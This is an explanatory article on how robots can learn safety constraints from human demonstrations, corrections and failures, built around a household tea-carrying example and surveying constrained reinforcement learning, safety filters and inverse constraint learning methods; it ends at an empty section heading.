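# Learning robot safety constraints from demonstrations, corrections and observed failures

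## What a safety constraint is and how a robot uses one

In robotics, a safety constraint is a limit that a robot must not cross, no matter how much crossing it would help the task. Engineers have written these limits by hand for decades, for example as a minimum distance from a wall or a maximum contact force. A robot that works in a home also needs limits that nobody has written down, and robot learning researchers study how it could infer them. The evidence comes from demonstrations (recorded runs of a task by a person or an expert controller), corrections (pushes, stops or spoken instructions that change what the robot is doing) and observed failures.

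Suppose a robot carries hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa, and the shortest route takes the cup over an open laptop. Several people have shown the robot the task, and all of them took a longer route. None of them spilled anything or mentioned the laptop. The robot has to work out that they avoided the laptop deliberately, and that it must do the same even when somebody wants the tea quickly. If they had taken the detour only because they liked walking past the window, it would express a preference, which is a wish about how a task is done that a large enough gain can outweigh.

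### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task mathematically using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving scores. A state, s, contains everything that matters for what happens next, including where the arm is, how fast it is moving, how full the cup is and where the laptop lies. An action, a, is something the robot can do in that state, such as sending a command to its joints. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here one trip with the tea. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. The reward, r(s, a), is a number that measures how well the task is going, and the robot tries to maximize the total. Delivering the tea might earn 100 points, minus one point for every second on the way.

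A constraint adds a second function, c(s, a), which is positive wherever the limit is broken. The robot then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

E is the average over chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the tea, c could be 10 minus the horizontal distance in centimetres between cup and laptop when the cup holds liquid, and −1 when it is empty. A full cup 25 centimetres away gives c = −15, which satisfies the constraint. A full cup directly over the keyboard gives c = 10, which violates it regardless of the reward. The distance is a feature, a measured property of the scene or motion that can be used to state a constraint.

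Much of the literature solves a looser problem, replacing the limit at every step with a limit on the expected total, E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε, where c is now a nonnegative cost and ε is a budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint whenever the budget exceeds the lowest cost that any trajectory could achieve. If each trip that passes over the laptop costs 1, every other trip costs 0, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.01, then a policy that takes the shortcut once in a hundred trips satisfies the constraint. In a household that drinks five cups of tea a day, the robot would carry tea over the laptop about once every three weeks.

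Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, attribute the problem to averaging. The budget applies to the average over all starting points and trajectories, so single runs can break the limit even when the policy is optimal. On benchmark tasks with quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft, they found that a budget-based method allowed more unsafe behaviour than their own method, which imposes the limit at every step. Earlier step-by-step methods tended to be more cautious than necessary. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by turning the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action. This suits costs that add up, such as wear on a joint. For a robot carrying tea over a laptop, the threshold would have to stay at zero, and a total budget of zero is equivalent to a limit of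 zero at every step.

Under the hard form, the problem has no solution if the robot starts out holding the cup over the keyboard, because no policy can satisfy the constraint. In such states, Li and colleagues have the robot ignore the reward and minimize the worst future violation instead.

### Why the limit stays out of the reward

A robot that maximises reward will carry the tea over the laptop if the gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty for doing so. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each crossing is therefore simpler than imposing a constraint, but it doesn't rule out the crossing. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and crossing saves 5 seconds, each worth 1 point. The robot goes round, because it would lose 20 points to gain 5. If it is then told that the guest is in a hurry, so that each second is worth 5 points, it goes over the keyboard, because the time saved is now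 worth 25 points.

Even professionals get these penalties wrong when they design reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared how each scored a car that drives well but crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher, because the points the car gained by driving, or lost by standing still, outweighed the collision penalty. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US, although one came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

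For the budgeted problem, Liu and colleagues explain that there is a penalty weight at which the penalised problem and the constrained one agree. That weight depends on the reward, so someone has to find it again when the task changes or when how urgent it is changes. Knox and colleagues also discuss a practical objection to raising the penalty, which is that a learner that still drives badly may respond by not moving at all, but they think careful training can get round this.

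A constraint kept separate from the cost function can be reused unchanged in other tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) notes that a constraint can also be easier for a person to interpret than a cost function. A householder can read and dispute the rule "never over the laptop", but not a weight of 37.2 on a distance term.

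Even with this separation, someone still has to write the limit, which is hard in a home. Robotics has mostly treated safety as avoiding physical states such as collisions and excessive force. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of limit, such as not putting a blanket on a space heater or giving a one-year-old an uncut blueberry. They judge it infeasible to list all such limits. Each depends on what the objects are and what people do with them, and a map of shapes does not contain that information.

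The tea limit, for example, doesn't apply when the cup is empty, probably doesn't apply when the mug has a tight lid, and perhaps doesn't apply when the laptop is in a waterproof case. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the robot's arm touches only the lamp, moving the lamp can drag the pitcher off the table. A person who wrote rules for lamps and rules for pitchers would very likely have missed this hazard.

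### The failure set and the unsafe set

In everyday speech, people use "unsafe" for two different sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when tea has spilled into a keyboard. The unsafe set contains the states from which a given robot no longer has a guaranteed way to avoid the failure set. Control theorists call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube because they can compute it by working backwards in time from the failure set.

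In the laptop example, the failure set contains only the states in which the keyboard is wet. The unsafe set also includes states in which an open, full cup is above the laptop and the keyboard is still dry, because one jolt to the arm would put tea on the keys and no reaction would be quick enough to stop it. The unsafe set extends further out on the side from which the robot approaches, because an arm swinging towards the laptop at full speed needs room to brake. When the arm moves very slowly, this extra margin shrinks almost to nothing. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, using a car in a forest. The failure set is the trees, and the unsafe set includes every combination of position and speed from which the driver can no longer miss them.

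A single number expresses the idea. Let h(s) be positive once harm has happened and zero or less before that, and define

V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t of h(sₜ) ]

V(s) measures the worst moment of the best trip the robot can still make from state s. Where V(s) is positive, the robot will fail whatever it does next. Li and colleagues use this form for a world without chance events. Qadri and colleagues also account for the worst possible disturbance, which in the tea example would be the jolt to the arm. The formula also shows why *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats harmless-looking actions as the basic problem of safe control. An action can break no limit when the robot takes it and still lead to a state where V is positive.

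The failure set is the same for every robot and load, but the unsafe set depends on both. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds under a controller that ignored the liquid, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. A controller that modelled the liquid took 0.87 seconds to stop and kept the tilt near 5 degrees. Because the gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, a robot carrying a full cup must begin to stop sooner than one carrying an empty cup.

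### Planner, safety filter and written rule

A robot can apply a constraint before it moves. Its planner compares candidate trajectories, discards any in which c is positive at some step, and picks the remaining one with the highest reward. The route over the laptop has the highest reward overall but violates the constraint, so the planner picks the route around the table. This check is only as reliable as the planner's forecast. If someone slides the laptop across the table after the robot has set off, the approved route may pass over it.

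A safety filter checks each proposed action against a constraint while the robot is moving, and blocks or changes any action that would violate it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the monitor rejects the action. One scheme switches to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region, which interferes least but can make the robot jerk back and forth there. Another picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, and does so many times a second. To guarantee safety, the robot must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter must keep it within the set of such states. The experiment with the water shows that freezing is a poor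 fallback for a robot carrying a full cup.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for almost exactly the tea problem. Their robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. A language model, GPT-4o, received the names of the held object and of each object in the scene and returned pairs such as "laptop, above". The system then fitted a smooth shape around the laptop and the space over it, with a function h that is zero on the surface and positive outside (the sign is the reverse of the h above). Forty-five times a second the filter chose the joint velocities closest to the command for which

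dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the cup's maximum approach speed falls as it nears the surface and reaches zero at the surface. To make the arm more careful with water, the team replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4.

They then had people steer the arm by remote control. With a cup of water in a scene of books and a laptop, the arm violated some constraint 59 per cent of the time without a filter, 42 per cent with a filter that knew only about collisions, and never with the full filter. This last result tests only the enforcement, because the language model itself had supplied the limits. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints with known answers, the model found 99 per cent of the correct constraints, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were correct, so a robot that obeyed them all would make many unnecessary detours. CORE, a later system for mobile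 robots, infers its limits from camera images. Tsai and colleagues similarly report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from a misread situation or a misplaced boundary, not from poor enforcement of a correct one.

The constraint can also be a written rule that a program checks against a plan. Such rules are often written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". For example, a full cup must always stay out of the space above electronics, and the robot must not let go of the cup until the person has hold of it. Safety Chip, a system that Tsai and colleagues describe, tracks these rules while the robot acts and rejects high-level steps that would break them. Unlike a distance to a laptop, a rule can cover the order of events and what has already happened. The check still depends on accurate information. If the robot's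 records list the cup as empty when there is still tea in it, a plan to move it over electronics will pass.

### What people's behaviour and past accidents can tell

Planners, filters and rule checkers all need a source of constraints. Inverse constraint learning infers unknown constraints from demonstrations of behaviour that obeys them.

Demonstrations show which rewarding shortcuts people declined, but not why. Kim and colleagues observe that inferring constraints from demonstrations tends to forbid far too much, ruling out everything the expert happened not to do. A robot might then learn to avoid the laptop, the rug and the left half of the room. Qadri and colleagues prove that even perfect demonstrations identify the unsafe set, not the failure set.

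A correction shows when a person objected and roughly what they wanted instead, but not whether they feared an accident or just preferred something else. Telling the two apart requires a separate test. Corrections are also imprecise. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), people pushed a moving robot arm to change how it did its task. A push meant to fix one thing often disturbed others, so the robot learned changes nobody had intended. The robot also stored what it learned as weights in its reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward could still outweigh it.

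A failure shows that a course of events ends in harm, but not how much earlier the robot should have acted differently. Failures are also scarce in the data. Most robot datasets contain successful expert runs, according to Sinha and colleagues, and collecting failures may endanger people and robots. Some harm is already on record, though. Tsai and colleagues point to ASIMOV, a project that generates robot safety scenarios partly from hospital injury reports.

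## Inferring constraints from the shortcuts demonstrators avoid

If a competent demonstrator repeatedly avoids a route that would have earned more reward, a constraint probably forbids it. Most inverse constraint learning relies on this inference. To infer that a constraint forbids moving over a laptop, for example, the robot has to know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and which other routes they could have taken. It also has to assume that they were skilled enough to notice the shortcut.

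*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) infers constraints by comparing other routes with the expert's. A route with a higher reward must break a constraint, or the expert would have taken it. A route with a lower reward gives no evidence, because the expert would avoid it anyway. When the rewards are equal, the paper's informal account treats a route the expert never takes as a violation, but its formal condition attaches an extra cost only to actions with a strictly higher reward. The formal version makes more sense in a home, since someone who always walks round the left side of a table has not shown that the right side is dangerous.

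### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

The 2018 paper *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* already used this comparison to collect candidate constraints, but it gave no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. They start from a model of the task that lacks only the constraint: it contains the states, the actions, what each action does, and the reward. They also assume that people are good at the task without being perfect, so that the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

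P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys the constraint C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey C, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a set D of N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(D | C) = ∏ᵢ exp(R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so a learner can raise this number only by shrinking Z(C), which it does by forbidding trajectories that are likely under the model but that nobody demonstrated. If any demonstration breaks a constraint, the product is 0. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

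Suppose the route over the laptop takes 4 steps, the route round the table takes 6, and each step costs one point, so that probability is proportional to exp(−length). Without a constraint, the long route has probability

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119

and five demonstrations of it in a row have probability 0.119⁵, or about 0.000024. If a constraint closes the space above the laptop, the long route is the only one left, and each demonstration has probability 1. One demonstration thus favours the constraint by a factor of about 8, and five favour it by a factor of about 42,000.

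The second factor depends heavily on how strongly people are assumed to prefer short routes. Scobee and Sastry's model multiplies the reward by a parameter, β, and people act at random when β is 0. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the long route has probability 0.45 even without a constraint, and five demonstrations favour the constraint by a factor of only 54. This calculation also assumes that the five family members chose their routes independently. If four of them copied the first, the five trips provide little more evidence than one.

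A real room offers many candidate constraints, and the ones a learner infers depend heavily on its hypothesis space, the set of constraints it can consider. If that space includes every combination of states and actions, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry instead consider one state, action or feature at a time. For each candidate, their algorithm computes the share of predicted trajectories that would touch it. It discards candidates that a demonstration touches, adds the remaining candidate with the largest share to the constraint set, and recomputes the predictions. It stops when another addition would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations, as judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

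If the room has two more routes, one of 5 steps across a rug and one of 9 steps through the hall, the search first closes the space over the laptop, which accounts for 66 per cent of the predicted trips. It then closes the rug, which accounts for 72 per cent of the remaining trips. The demonstrated route now has a probability of 0.95, and the search stops under the threshold that Scobee and Sastry use. It leaves the hall open because hardly anyone would go that way anyway. But it also rules out carrying tea across the rug, which people may have avoided only because they had just vacuumed it.

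A greedy search like this can miss the best combination of constraints, but after i rounds it has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would have removed. This lower bound is 75 per cent after two rounds and never falls below 63 per cent.

On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the constraints the search selected agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any trajectory would have used that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the search matched the demonstrations closely but selected many constraints that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, after estimating the reward from walks through the same space when it was empty.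 The search found the obstacle in the middle but did not mark every cell it covered. It also wrongly marked three other cells, each a foot square.

A single careless demonstration can prevent the method from learning a constraint. If one person carries a full cup over the laptop once without spilling, the search can no longer select the laptop constraint. The formula is also exact only when an action always has the same result, which is not true of moving a cup of liquid.

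### A neural network in place of the list

Scobee and Sastry's search requires a list of the states and a model of what every action does, which is impractical for an arm whose joints can take any angle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network, ζ(s, a), that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps.

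Training alternates between two stages. First, the robot learns a policy in a simulator that earns as much reward as possible under the current network. Before the network has learned anything useful, this policy takes the tea straight over the laptop. The learner then compares the policy's trips with the demonstrations and adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

(average over demonstrations of ∇θ log ζ(τ)) − (average over the policy's trips of ∇θ log ζ(τ))

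This update raises the scores of what people did and lowers the scores of what only the policy did. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The robot then trains again and finds the best shortcut that is still allowed, and the cycle repeats until its trips resemble the demonstrations.

The first stage takes a lot of computation because it involves solving a reinforcement learning problem. Malik and colleagues therefore use one policy's trips for several updates of the network. They reweight each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and they train a fresh policy once the old one is no longer a good substitute for it. In tests on a simulated running robot, both reweighting the steps and stopping the updates early were important.

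Malik and colleagues ran their largest test on a simulated four-legged robot whose state takes 113 numbers to describe. The robot runs backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint closed off part of the ground behind it. Their method and a competing one adapted from imitation learning both produced policies that matched the expert. The methods differed only when the team transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and the four-legged one with two legs disabled. With constraints from the competing method or from an ordinary classifier, these robots never broke the true limit, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored it, because those constraints closed off too much of the space. Only the constraints from Malik and colleagues' method let the new robots perform as well as an expert. For the point-shaped robot, the researchers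 had to train the network on position alone, because that robot had nothing else in common with the four-legged one.

A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned the right constraint. For example, a robot that never leaves the kitchen will not spill tea on a laptop in the living room, even if it has not learned to keep tea away from laptops.

### Several tasks with one constraint

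Kim and colleagues address the tendency to forbid too much by learning from several tasks at once. They treat the problem as a game between a policy, which tries to earn reward, and a constraint, which an opponent chooses to separate the policy from the demonstrator. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f when the robot follows policy π, and πᴱ for the demonstrator's policy. With one task, the goal is

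minimise over π: J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r), subject to max over c of [ J(π, c) − J(πᴱ, c) ] ≤ 0

The robot looks for the policy that earns the most while no candidate constraint c charges it more than it charges the demonstrator. A weight λ turns this into a single game:

max over c and λ > 0, min over π: J(πᴱ, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

With K tasks, each task k has its own reward rₖ, policy πₖ, demonstrator πₖᴱ and weight λₖ, but all of them share one constraint:

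max over c, min over π₁…π_K, max over λ₁…λ_K > 0: Σₖ [ J(πₖᴱ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc) ]

Demonstrations of other tasks help because they take people through places they had no reason to visit during the first task. Suppose the family also shows the robot how to water the plants, and carries a full watering can across the rug to reach them. This demonstration violates the constraint against carrying full containers over the rug, so the learner drops that constraint. It keeps the constraint against carrying them over the laptop, because nobody does that in any of the demonstrations.

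Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with ten goals and walls that the robot could walk through for a penalty. They checked the learned constraint at 100 points on a grid. A network trained on one task identified all the walls but also wrongly marked 15 of the 64 free cells as forbidden, including seven of the ten cells in the column that held the goals. Averaging ten separately trained networks did no better, with 16 free cells marked as forbidden. The network trained jointly on all ten tasks classified every cell correctly.

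It is less clear how many tasks a home would need. To guarantee that the learner identifies the true constraint, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, or 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each. They consider this goal too strong and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough tasks ensure that the robot is nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average. This is a weak guarantee for a hard limit, because an unusual errand on which the robot spills the tea may barely affect the average.

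Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a single penalty added to two different rewards cannot be relied on to explain both demonstrators. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate weight λₖ to scale the constraint for each task. With only one task, the weight is unnecessary because the learned cost can absorb it, according to Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They drop the constrained training stage, train the policy on r − c directly, and report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods on simulated robots. This greatly reduces tuning, but the learned cost is scaled to suit one reward, which brings back the penalty-weight problem.

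### Learning without knowing the reward

So far the robot has had to know what people were trying to achieve. Lindner and colleagues remove that requirement. They describe each demonstrator's policy by its expected feature totals, f(π), such as the seconds a full cup spends near the laptop, and they assume that the cost of breaking each constraint is a weighted sum of these totals. A mixture of safe policies is then safe too, and so is every policy in the set

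S = { π : f(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(πᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 }

The policies known to be safe are those in the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Suppose one person's trips average 4 seconds near a laptop and none near a vase, another's average none near the laptop and 6 near the vase, and a third person's average none near either. The hull is then a triangle. A new policy that averages 2 seconds near each object lies inside it, so the robot may use it. A policy that averages 3 seconds near the laptop and 4 near the vase lies outside, so the robot must avoid it, even though it may be harmless. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe.

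The guarantee applies to expected totals, so it is a hard limit only when the demonstrated total is zero, as it is for full cups above the laptop. The total may also be zero for full cups above the rug, in which case the robot will avoid carrying them there just as strictly. Without knowing the reward, the robot cannot distinguish a shortcut that people avoided from a place they had no reason to go.

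The method lets a robot do anything whose feature totals fall inside the hull. In Lindner and colleagues' driving example, demonstrations of left and right turns let a car learn to go straight on. Kim and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their objection that the method makes a robot replay mixtures of old behaviour, which may serve it very badly on a new task. The objection is stronger when the features are detailed, because a new task will then almost always have totals that nobody demonstrated. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators obey the same limits, which people who share a home may not.

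### Confidence, recorded data and single steps

All of these methods return a single constraint, however few demonstrations they are given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Bayesian version in which the network outputs a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. This is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that act roughly like counts of evidence for and against. The distribution is wide when there is little evidence.

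If the robot then uses only the average of this distribution, it discards the information about uncertainty. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and uses the value that the true permissibility exceeds with that probability. For a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3, the average is 0.75, but the value at 90 per cent confidence is about 0.58. With ten times the evidence (parameters 90 and 30), the average is unchanged and the value at 90 per cent confidence rises to about 0.70. The constraint is therefore strict when the robot has few demonstrations and loosens as it sees more. If the best policy under the strict constraint collects too little reward, the system reports that it needs more demonstrations.

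This is useful in a household because the robot could ask to see the task again instead of guessing. But the confidence level is only as reliable as the model behind it. The method assumes that demonstrators act optimally, and a network that receives the cup's position but not what is in it can't learn the laptop constraint, no matter how many extra trips the demonstrators make.

Another drawback of the alternating methods is that the robot has to try each shortcut before the learner can rule it out, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be in a home. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, a method that uses only recorded data. It uses the records and their rewards to estimate how a robot would behave if it earned more than the expert, and extracts constraints from that behaviour.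 It also favours constraints that forbid few things, so that they transfer better. Quan and colleagues report that it recovered constraints more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But the records must include at least parts of the rewarding shortcuts, which a family's videos of careful tea-carrying would not.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise Malik and colleagues for multiplying scores along a whole trajectory. If ten steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the trajectory scores 0.045, and the robot gets almost no credit for returning to safety after one odd step. The opposite error can also occur, when a very high reward makes a trajectory look attractive although several of its steps score only about 0.5.

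Their algorithm, SafeQIL, therefore evaluates single steps. It learns a Q-value for each action, the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. The robot receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also pushes the Q-value of an action in an unfamiliar state below that of the closest demonstrated state, which encourages a robot that has drifted towards the laptop to steer back. Papadopoulos and Vouros report favourable results against earlier methods on benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. However, when it is uncertain whether a state is familiar, the limit on Q-values holds only on average, so a high enough reward might still draw the robot into an unfamiliar state. SafeQIL also learns a policy without trying to recover the constraint itself, so it produces no rule that the householder could inspect or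 the robot could use in another task.

### How far the benchmarks are from a home

The standard benchmark comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues, who built it because earlier teams had each designed their own tests. It has five simulated robots with a limit on how far they may go in one direction, and a driving task that uses recorded motorway traffic and has limits on speed and on the distance to other cars. One of the robots is a pendulum that gets more reward on the left, where it may not swing too far, so the reward encourages it to break the constraint. The benchmark measures the violation rate, the probability that a trajectory breaks the true constraint. It also measures the reward a robot collects before its first violation, which identifies robots that stay safe by doing nothing.

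Researchers can calculate a violation rate only if they know the true constraint. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so they wrote the constraints themselves and generated demonstrations with programs trained to maximise reward while obeying them. This makes the scores comparable, but it also means that the demonstrations largely fit the assumptions of the learning methods. A person carrying tea gets distracted, takes detours and has habits that no reward function describes. Scobee and Sastry did use human demonstrators, but their 16 volunteers carried nothing and had only one obstacle to avoid.

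The constraints are also much simpler than household ones. A limit on a robot's position along one axis is a fixed line, whereas the laptop constraint moves with the laptop. Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit and a diagonal boundary almost exactly, but only after restricting the learner to linear functions of speed for the first and position for the second. In a home, someone would first have to work out that the relevant quantity is the distance between a full, open container and an electronic device.

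Twelve of the 18 methods listed in Liu and colleagues' survey assume that the demonstrations cover the environment fully, but a family might show the robot a task only three or four times. The simulator in which the robot practises will also differ from the real room, and *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* shows that such a mismatch can make the inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

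## Inferring constraints from the optimality of a single demonstration

Likelihood methods compare whole routes, so they need many demonstrations or a simulator to try the alternatives. Another family of methods learns more from each demonstration by checking, at every point, whether a small change to the path would have earned more reward. If it would have, and a competent demonstrator did not make the change, a constraint must have prevented it at that point.

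A single demonstration can be enough to identify a constraint. In a test from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, a simulated vehicle would slip on hills steeper than an unknown limit. The learner had a map of the slopes and knew that the limit concerned slope. From one safe path, it recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly, on a scale with steps of 0.005. It generated paths that scored better on the demonstrator's objective, each of which had to break the limit somewhere because the demonstration was optimal. Generating such paths is hard for machines with complicated motion, and later work used calculus instead.

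### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Suppose a person carries tea from the kitchen door to the sofa and chooses only how many centimetres, x, the cup passes to the side of the straight line at the halfway point. The reward is minus the sum of the squared lengths of the two halves of the trip, which is R(x) = −2x² after dropping a constant.

Without a constraint, the best choice is x = 0, but the person chose x = 30. The slope of R there is −4x = −120, so moving the cup one centimetre back towards the straight line would have gained about 120 points. Someone who wanted those points would have made that move if it were allowed. The cup must therefore have been touching the edge of a forbidden region at x = 30.

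The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, generalise this reasoning. They say that at the best solution of a constrained problem, limits block every remaining small improvement, and only limits that the solution touches can do the blocking. Let ξ be a demonstration that visits states s₁ to s_T. The unknown constraint is c(s; θ) ≤ 0, where θ stands for the numbers to be found, and the equations hₖ(ξ) = 0 express what the learner already knows, such as the laws of motion. The conditions are:

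- Stationarity: ∇R(ξ) = Σₜ λₜ ∇c(sₜ; θ) + Σₖ νₖ ∇hₖ(ξ)
- Feasibility: c(sₜ; θ) ≤ 0 and hₖ(ξ) = 0
- Non-negative multipliers: λₜ ≥ 0
- Complementary slackness: λₜ c(sₜ; θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope in every direction, and the multipliers λₜ and νₖ measure how strongly each limit pushes on the path. Stationarity means these pushes exactly cancel the pull of the reward. The multipliers λₜ cannot be negative because a limit can only push a path out of the forbidden region. Complementary slackness means a limit has no influence at any step where the path does not touch it.

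In the tea example, c(x; θ) = θ − x, which has slope −1. Stationarity gives −120 = −λ, so λ = 120. Complementary slackness then gives 120(θ − 30) = 0, so θ = 30. If the person had walked straight ahead, λ would have been 0, and the robot would have learned only that θ is not above 0.

### Known shapes and guaranteed regions

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, turned these conditions into a search for θ. In their main examples, the forbidden region consists of boxes with unknown edges. A cup is outside a box if it is to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind, and ordinary optimisation cannot handle that "or". They therefore add a switch z, equal to 0 or 1, for each side. For a right edge at θ, the condition is

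x ≥ θ − M(1 − z)

where M is a very large number. When z is 1, the cup has to be to the right of the edge. When z is 0, the condition is so loose that it has no effect. At least one switch per box must be 1. Similar switches handle complementary slackness, where either the multiplier is zero or the cup touches that side. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which solvers can find an answer or prove that none exists.

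Usually many values of θ fit the demonstrations. To check whether a particular point is safe, the robot adds the requirement that the point is forbidden and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, every constraint that fits the demonstrations allows the point, so it is guaranteed safe. If requiring the point to be allowed leaves no solution, it is guaranteed unsafe. If both versions have solutions, the demonstrations don't determine whether the point is safe.

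A locally optimal demonstration, one that no small change could improve, satisfies the KKT conditions for the true constraint. The true constraint is therefore among those consistent with the demonstration, and any property shared by all the consistent constraints also holds for the true one. This guarantee requires that the constraint's assumed shape is correct and that the demonstrations are exactly optimal. For imperfect demonstrations, the program minimises the violation of the KKT conditions. Chou and colleagues say that the guarantee is then difficult to maintain, although the regions they recovered still tended to be conservative.

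Local optimality also does not establish how wide the forbidden region is. The bend at 30 centimetres reveals an edge, but a thin board there would explain it as well as a wide laptop. If the person had also considered the straight route and rejected it, x = 0 would have to be forbidden too, and so would everything between 0 and 30 if the region is a single box. Chou and colleagues prove that a robot can learn more under this stronger assumption, but the robot will wrongly treat safe ground as forbidden when the demonstrator has overlooked a better route.

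In their test closest to the tea problem, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to serve a drink at a bar without spilling it, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. People gave five imperfect demonstrations in virtual reality. From these, the program had to find 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar, the permitted tilt of the drink and the size of the customer's personal space. It recovered the safe and unsafe regions completely in 17.2 seconds. A competing method that sampled more efficient paths never learned that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits. However, the researchers had told the program which 15 numbers to look for.

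The program can also detect when its assumed shape is too simple. In a test with a quadrotor and six computer-generated demonstrations, no single box could explain the flights, so the algorithm added a second one.

A home contains far more constraints than a few demonstrations will touch. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) points out that in a cluttered home the guaranteed-safe region may be too small to plan in. In its method, the robot considers every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The robot plans a path that is safe with a chosen probability and updates the weights with what it senses on the way. This lets it proceed with the task, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the initial weights.

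### Other shapes and faster searches

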